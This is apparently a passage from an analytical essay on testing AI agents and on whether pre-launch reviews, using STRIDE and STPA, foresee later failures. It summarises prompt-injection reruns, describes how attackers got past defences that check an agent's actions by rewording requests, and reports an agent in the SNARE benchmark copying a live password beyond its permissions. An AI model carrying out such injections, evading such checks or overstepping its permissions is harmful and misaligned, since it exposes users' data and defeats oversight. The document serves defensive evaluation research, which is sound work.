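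Some newer benchmarks include failures that involve no attacker. *AgentCanary* (2026) separates how a risk enters an agent's work from the damage that follows. One of the entry routes it lists is "intrinsic failures", where the agent's own limitations cause trouble in an unclear or high-stakes task.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents only on harmless requests. It paired four agent programs with five models and ran each pair 500 times. In 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, the agent did something it had no permission to do. In one scenario, the user asked the agent only to migrate a database. The agent opened a file of live passwords and copied one into the new code, although it could have referred to the password without writing it out.

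That percentage does not estimate how often agents overstep in daily work. After a minimum number of runs for each type of failure, the software ran more of the scenarios in which the agent had failed most often, and it added small pressures to the prompts or files. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it inflates the rate. The differences between pairs are more informative: the rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%, and the agent program explained 56% of the variation, against 21% for the model. As in the rebuilt incidents, testing the model alone would have missed most of what mattered.

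### Rare attacks and defences that work

People who concentrate on attacks can fairly reply that incidents show what has already happened, and defenders also have to prepare for attacks that are rare or have not happened yet. A low count may even be a sign of success, which is how OWASP explained the small number of prompt injections in its incident data. If companies relax because the count is low, it could rise quickly.

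The rebuilt incidents give this reply some support. Wang and colleagues recreated twelve published prompt injections against released products, and the five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The hidden text had reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so in many cases the model received the instruction but did not carry it out. The team reran eight of the attacks after changes such as restoring missing product details. Five of the eight then worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four worked on each of the current models. Models seem to have become better at resisting these attacks, which would help explain why so few have caused harm. But the reruns also suggest that the 2 in 180 figure makes the current models look more resistant than they are.

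Attackers also adapt, while a shared database stays the same. Wang and colleagues tested defences that check an agent's actions, such as lists of permitted addresses and limits on spending. With these in place, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions. The team then rewrote some of the scenarios to achieve the same result in a different form, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. For example, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the team changed the request to ask for the balances as an attachment. A company therefore has to keep testing its defences against attack, whereas it can usually move on once it has fixed the cause of an accident.

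Incident counts also don't measure the size of the harm. An accidental deletion usually hurts one organisation, while a single malicious package can reach everyone who installs it. Counting each as one event makes attacks look less important than they are. The counts are therefore a good reason to add tests without an attacker, but a poor reason to drop tests with one. Kumar and colleagues say that the number of records in their registry should not decide what benchmarks test first.

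Some safeguards protect against both attacks and accidents. Filters that look for hidden instructions do nothing about accidents, but an account that can't delete live records protects them whether the agent is hijacked or makes a mistake. Asking the user to confirm important actions can also help in both cases. When a simulated user approved only the important actions that the task required, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. The effect on task completion varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed 21 of its 27 tasks, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7. Real users may also approve actions that the simulated one refused, particularly after dozens of requests in a day.

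## Do reviews find failures before they happen?

A company has to choose its safeguards before launch, when it has a review but no incidents to learn from. The most important property of a review method is therefore its recall, which is the share of later failures that the review had already described.

To measure directly whether reviews find failures before they happen, researchers need reviews written before a system went into use and a record of what later went wrong with it. The AI research that comes closest lacks at least one of these. Kumar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues started from events that had already happened. La Malfa and colleagues gave people finished descriptions of problems to sort, and Mylius analysed a scenario instead of a working deployment. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from software security, where people have long reviewed designs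 against lists of threats.

### Students with a list and a diagram

STRIDE is Microsoft's method for finding security threats in a software design. It is named after six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as another user or program), tampering, repudiation (denying something one has done), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining access one should not have). The analyst draws how data moves through the system, looks up which categories apply to each kind of part, and goes through a checklist of specific threats for each combination. A reviewer might apply a list of risks to a diagram of an AI agent in a similar way.

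In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how well 57 master's students applied the technique. The students analysed the design of a news publisher's online system, or a part of it. They had three lectures, about 50 pages of documentation, a supervised four-hour lab and about ten days to finish at home. In the third year of the study, the system also had controls on who could log in and what they could do.

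| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision (share of reported threats that were correct) | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

Most of what the teams reported was right, but they missed about two thirds of the threats. Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, one team found 53 of 55 threats and another found 8 of 60. Without the best team, the average share of threats found falls to about 29%.

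Two of the researchers decided what the teams should have found by picking out the threats on STRIDE's own checklist that could apply to the system. They counted a threat as missed if a team's report had no example of it. They accepted a reported threat only if it matched an entry on the checklist, fitted the stated assumptions and described a realistic attack. The two rarely disagreed, but the 36% is a share of checklist entries, not of real attacks. A team could lose marks for reporting a genuine danger that was not on the checklist.

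Even with the checklist in front of them, the students left out most of the entries that applied. The researchers saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. Their impression was that the number of entries overwhelmed people, since two of the categories had 16 and 20. Spending more hours did not reliably help teams identify more correct threats. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, and rated every step as easy or of normal difficulty. Even a catalogue with excellent coverage could fail in this way, because reviewers might not get through it.

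STRIDE may still have helped. In the third year, the teams wrote some security requirements before using it and more afterwards. Scandariato and colleagues had asked them to cover how users prove their identity, but at first every team assumed that some kind of login existed. None of their early access rules covered deleting information, either. After the STRIDE analysis, they added requirements for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. However, they were also looking at the system for a second time, and no group took a second look without STRIDE.

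### The same method with stricter marking

Two common ways to work through a STRIDE diagram are one part at a time and one interaction at a time. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared them using 45 students, nearly all in pairs, who spent about two hours on a home monitoring system. The study repeated a 2018 experiment that had 110 students in larger teams.

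| | By part | By interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour, 2018 | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Correct threats per hour, replication | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision, 2018 | 62% | 58% |
| Precision, replication | 40% | 43% |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants on these measures, but the replication did not show that the variants perform equally well. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 36% figure.

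Precision was 81% in the first two years of the study by Scandariato and colleagues but about half that in the replication, although the basic method was the same. The studies differed in the systems, the time allowed, the team sizes and the marking. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the students had left out its description or assumptions, and one team had 63 answers marked wrong. Percentages from separate studies can differ this much for reasons unrelated to the method, so anyone who compares ways of reviewing AI systems will need the same judges and rules for all of them.

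### Two teams on the same system

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues worked with professionals at two automotive companies. At each company, one team analysed a system using STRIDE and another analysed the same system using eSTRIDE, a variant in which people first decide which data and functions matter most and then concentrate on the parts of the system that handle them. The first company's system let drivers update a truck's software by phone, and the second's was a simulator for testing self-driving components.

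| | Truck updates | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats, STRIDE team | 12 | 40 |
| Correct threats, eSTRIDE team | 13 | 32 |
| Found by both teams | 6 | 14 |
| High-priority threats, STRIDE team | 4 | 6 |
| High-priority threats, eSTRIDE team | 8 | 15 |

The teams at each company found correct threats at about the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority ones. This gives some support to starting with what would do the most harm, as STPA does with losses, but the evidence is weak because each company had only one team per method. The researchers had also invented eSTRIDE and made the final decisions on priorities, although they checked unclear cases with the companies.

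The small overlap between the teams' findings is probably more important. The two teams at the first company found 19 different threats (12 + 13 − 6), and those at the second found 58 (40 + 32 − 14). Each team missed between 6 and 26 threats that the other team found in the same system.

The overlap also allows a rough guess at what both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Few marked fish suggest a large population. The same calculation gives

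estimated threats = (first team's threats × second team's threats) ÷ threats found by both

or 12 × 13 ÷ 6 = 26 for the truck system and 40 × 32 ÷ 14 ≈ 91 for the simulator. On these figures each team found between 35% and 50% of the total. The estimate assumes that one team's finding a threat doesn't change the chance that the other finds it, which is doubtful. Obvious threats attract both teams, which makes the estimate too low, while eSTRIDE directs people to different parts of the system, which makes it too high. But even without the estimate, the overlap is a good argument for having a second team review anything dangerous.

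### What practitioners know about their own record

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes the experience of 13 practitioners at seven large organisations that regularly review their software. Most were enthusiastic about the reviews but found it hard to show that they made systems safer, and one called the belief that they did "an article of faith".

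They did remember a few successes, including a review during procurement that they credited with later preventing a ransomware attack. Such stories may well be true, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate without a count of the attacks that reviews failed to foresee. One participant suggested checking reviews against penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into the system. These tests would be a better standard than the method's own checklist because a successful break-in shows that the weakness exists, though they would reveal only the weaknesses that the testers thought of.

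Finding a failure doesn't prevent it either. Verreydt and colleagues heard that follow-up mostly depended on the development team and its priorities, that many reviews covered systems already in use, and that people seldom updated the reviews. A company can therefore suffer a failure that its own review described. That failure still counts towards the review's recall, so a study needs to record what reviewers found separately from what anyone did about it.

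### What should carry over to AI

The percentages shouldn't carry over to AI systems. Most participants in these experiments were students, the systems were well documented, and STRIDE deals with attacks. It has no obvious category for an agent that misreads an instruction, although most of the real harms Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no attacker. A diagram also reveals less about an AI system. A student who sees an unencrypted connection can work out that somebody might listen in, but a diagram gives no similar clue to how a language model will behave. A supplier can also replace the model after the review, and the diagram would stay the same.

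The reviewers' behaviour is much more likely to carry over, because it has little to do with the technology. They skipped entries in a list they had in front of them, didn't notice how much they had missed, and found different things from colleagues who studied the same system.

AI catalogues are also no easier to apply in full than the students' checklist. The students would have had to consider an average of 214 threats if they had applied the checklist to every part of their diagrams. A reviewer who applied the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains to each of ten parts of an agent would have 240 combinations. The students avoided much of this work by treating similar parts as one, and AI reviewers would need a comparable shortcut.

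### Google's experience with STPA

The most striking claim of foresight for a method that starts from the system comes from Google. Mylius quotes a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas of a pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the pilot was well worth the engineers' time. But the estimate concerns incidents that had already occurred, and Thomas is a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. It also doesn't show how many incidents the analysis would have missed.

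In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, Google describes a significant outage. A Google program reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service used less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a share that was far too small. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could step in, but nobody received a warning about the pending change, and the cut caused the outage.

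STPA suits this case well because the program did what its designers intended, and an analyst who asks what happens if the feedback is wrong will find the problem quite directly. The article adds that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in other systems, spending a few engineer-weeks on each analysis, and fixed problems before they caused outages. It doesn't report how many outages came from problems the analyses had missed, or how many of the scenarios turned out not to matter.

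*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw in Google Maps that was found through analysis rather than after an outage. A system received lists of closed roads from outside organisations, compared each list with the previous one, and sent only the changes to the map. If the map failed to add a closure, the next comparison showed no change, so the system never tried again, and drivers would have seen the closed road as open. According to one slide, the incident "never happened, because we used STPA". The analysis took about 26 hours of engineers' time.

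The flaw is convincing, because anyone who understands the design can follow how the closure gets lost. The claim about the incident is harder to check, because somebody might have found the flaw in an ordinary test, or a repair elsewhere might have removed it by chance. To know how much STPA added, Google would have needed another team to review the same design without using STPA.

### Why hindsight flatters a method

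People who know how a system failed have a large advantage when they judge whether a method would have predicted the failure, because they know which parts of the system to draw in detail. Someone who has heard about Google's outage will include the path that carries usage figures to the program, which others may reduce to a single box labelled "monitoring".

People looking back after a failure also know which finding to pick out. Suppose an analysis produces 300 scenarios, and one of them matches a later outage. Afterwards, that scenario looks like a prediction. But if the engineers had time to deal with only 30 scenarios and no good way to rank them, there was a 10% chance that they would have dealt with this one.

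The word "prevented" hides further steps. Suppose that an analysis has a 60% chance of finding a flaw, the company has a 50% chance of deciding to fix it, and the engineers have an 80% chance of finishing in time. The chance of preventing the failure is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

People who look back and ask only whether the method could have found the flaw will usually say yes, and may forget the other steps. Advocates also naturally retell the incidents that their method explains well, which adds to the problem.

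### An aviation trial that kept the answers back

Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a trial that avoided part of this problem. Specialists from NASA and from aviation authorities, including those of the United States and the European Union, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The participants did not learn which failures and weaknesses had emerged in operation until they had finished their analysis. They then compared these with both sets of findings and concluded that STPA had found real flaws "overlooked by independent teams using existing methods".

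This is much better evidence than a reconstruction by people who know the cause. It is also the closest of these studies to what is needed for AI, because it judged the reviews against events from operation. But its eleven key findings omit the share of events that the participants had foreseen and the number of false alarms. Thomas also had an interest in the result as a developer of the method. A trial on systems with known problems doesn't show what reviewers would report about a system that runs well.

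Another key finding is weaker. Most participants believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation problems more reliably than current practice. The aircraft's two crashes were already famous, so this opinion has the drawbacks of hindsight that the rest of the trial was meant to avoid.

### A test for AI reviews

A proper test would start with companies that are about to launch AI systems. Each company would describe its system's tools, permissions, data and users. Teams would review the systems from these descriptions, and an outside body would keep dated copies of the reviews that nobody could change.

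The organisers would assign each team at random to one of four groups. The first would use a general list, such as the MIT taxonomy. The second would use a list for the type of system, such as OWASP's for agents. The third would use STPA, and the fourth would have no aid. The fourth group is needed because good engineers find many problems without an aid, and a catalogue shouldn't get credit for those. All teams would have the same documents and the same amount of time. No team would use more than one aid, because its members would still remember the first when they used the second.

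Training would be the hardest part to make fair. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that two days were too short for people to become good at drawing control structures. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. Experience doesn't guarantee good results either. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes the audit of a government-funded project that had run for years without the expected results, although its engineers were highly experienced. The audit used a worksheet from a published STPA standard.

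The test should include a similar check on whether each team followed its method. But the main comparison should still include teams that didn't, because a company considering a method needs to know if many people can't follow it properly after reasonable training.

The organisers would also have to fix the matching rules before anything went wrong. For a deletion like Replit's, they might look like this.

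| Wording in the review | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Tool misuse" | No match |
| "The agent could delete customers' records" | Partial match, because it names the harm but not how it could come about |
| "The project's tests write to the live database, so running them could delete customers' records" | Full match |

Judges would then compare the incidents with the reviews without knowing which aid each team had used. An editor would first have to remove giveaway phrases such as "unsafe control action". Mixing in decoys, which are incidents that happened in similar systems but not in the one under review, would also help. If a group's reviews match 40% of the real incidents and 30% of the decoys, most of its apparent success comes from listing so many possible failures that some match any incident.

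The incidents would have to come from companies' logs, support requests and interviews with staff, because public databases would miss most of them. The people who collect the incidents should not see the reviews, or they will look hardest for the failures the reviews predicted.

Serious warnings pose the most awkward problem, because somebody may get hurt if the organisers keep them secret, but a failure that the company prevents doesn't count towards recall. An independent safety officer could read every review and pass on anything urgent, and testers could then try to trigger the failure in an offline copy of the unrepaired system. Wang and colleagues have shown that such copies are feasible for many incidents with agents. The organisers would need to count these cases separately, because a failure that testers can trigger would not necessarily have happened otherwise.

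### How large the test would have to be

Suppose the companies record 50 incidents and one group's reviews had described 20 of them, a recall of 40%. If the incidents are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.136

or about 14 percentage points either way. The true recall could easily be as low as 26% or as high as 54%. A margin of 5 points would take about 370 incidents.

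In practice the margin would be wider, because incidents from the same system often resemble one another. Suppose the 50 incidents come from five systems, ten from each, and that review outcomes (foreseen or missed) have a correlation of 0.2 between any two incidents from the same system. The 50 incidents then carry about as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 18 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 23 points.

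Differences between teams would make matters worse. In the first two years of the STRIDE study, the standard deviation of recall between teams was 25 points. If AI review teams vary as much, comparing two aids to within 10 points would take about 48 teams for each, since

1.96 × √(2 × 0.25² ÷ 48) ≈ 0.10

With four groups, that makes 192 teams. Professionals may vary less than students, but the results of a trial with two or three teams per method would depend mostly on who was on each team.

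A smaller trial could copy the aviation project and use failures that have already happened but are not widely known. Teams would get a description of each system as it was before the failure. The trial would take weeks instead of years. The Replit case is too well known to be useful. Help from a language model that may have been trained on reports of the incidents wouldn't be useful either. The organisers should also include systems with no known failures, so that teams can't assume every system has a failure to find.

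### Warnings that have not come true

Because recall ignores false alarms, the test has to count them separately. It would be easy to get this wrong by treating every warning that hasn't come true as false. Suppose a review correctly warns that an agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting customers' records. The chance that this doesn't happen in five years is

0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

So nine out of ten correct warnings would still look like mistakes after five years. An incident can confirm a warning, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the warning was wrong.

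A warning is a false alarm if the failure can't happen in the system as described, for example because the agent has no tool that could cause it. Scandariato and colleagues marked threats in roughly this way, asking whether each one was applicable and realistic. Many warnings will still be impossible to settle, and the results should include a count of them.

| What became of the warning | Number |
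|---|---|
| The failure occurred | 12 |
| Testers reproduced the failure in a copy of the system | 28 |
| The failure was impossible in this system | 20 |
| The wording was too vague to check | 10 |
| The failure was possible in principle, but nobody saw or reproduced it | 30 |

Between 40% and 70% of the warnings were sound, depending on how many of the 30 unsettled ones turn out to be. Counting only warnings about failures that occurred would give 12%, which would be very unfair to the reviewers.

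Reviewers could make the unsettled warnings more informative by giving each one a probability. If a hundred unrelated warnings were each rated at 2% a year, about two of the failures should happen in the first year. Ten failures would strongly suggest that the reviewers had rated the risks too low. No failures would be much weaker evidence that they had rated the risks too high, because even with accurate ratings the chance of a year without any is about 13%.
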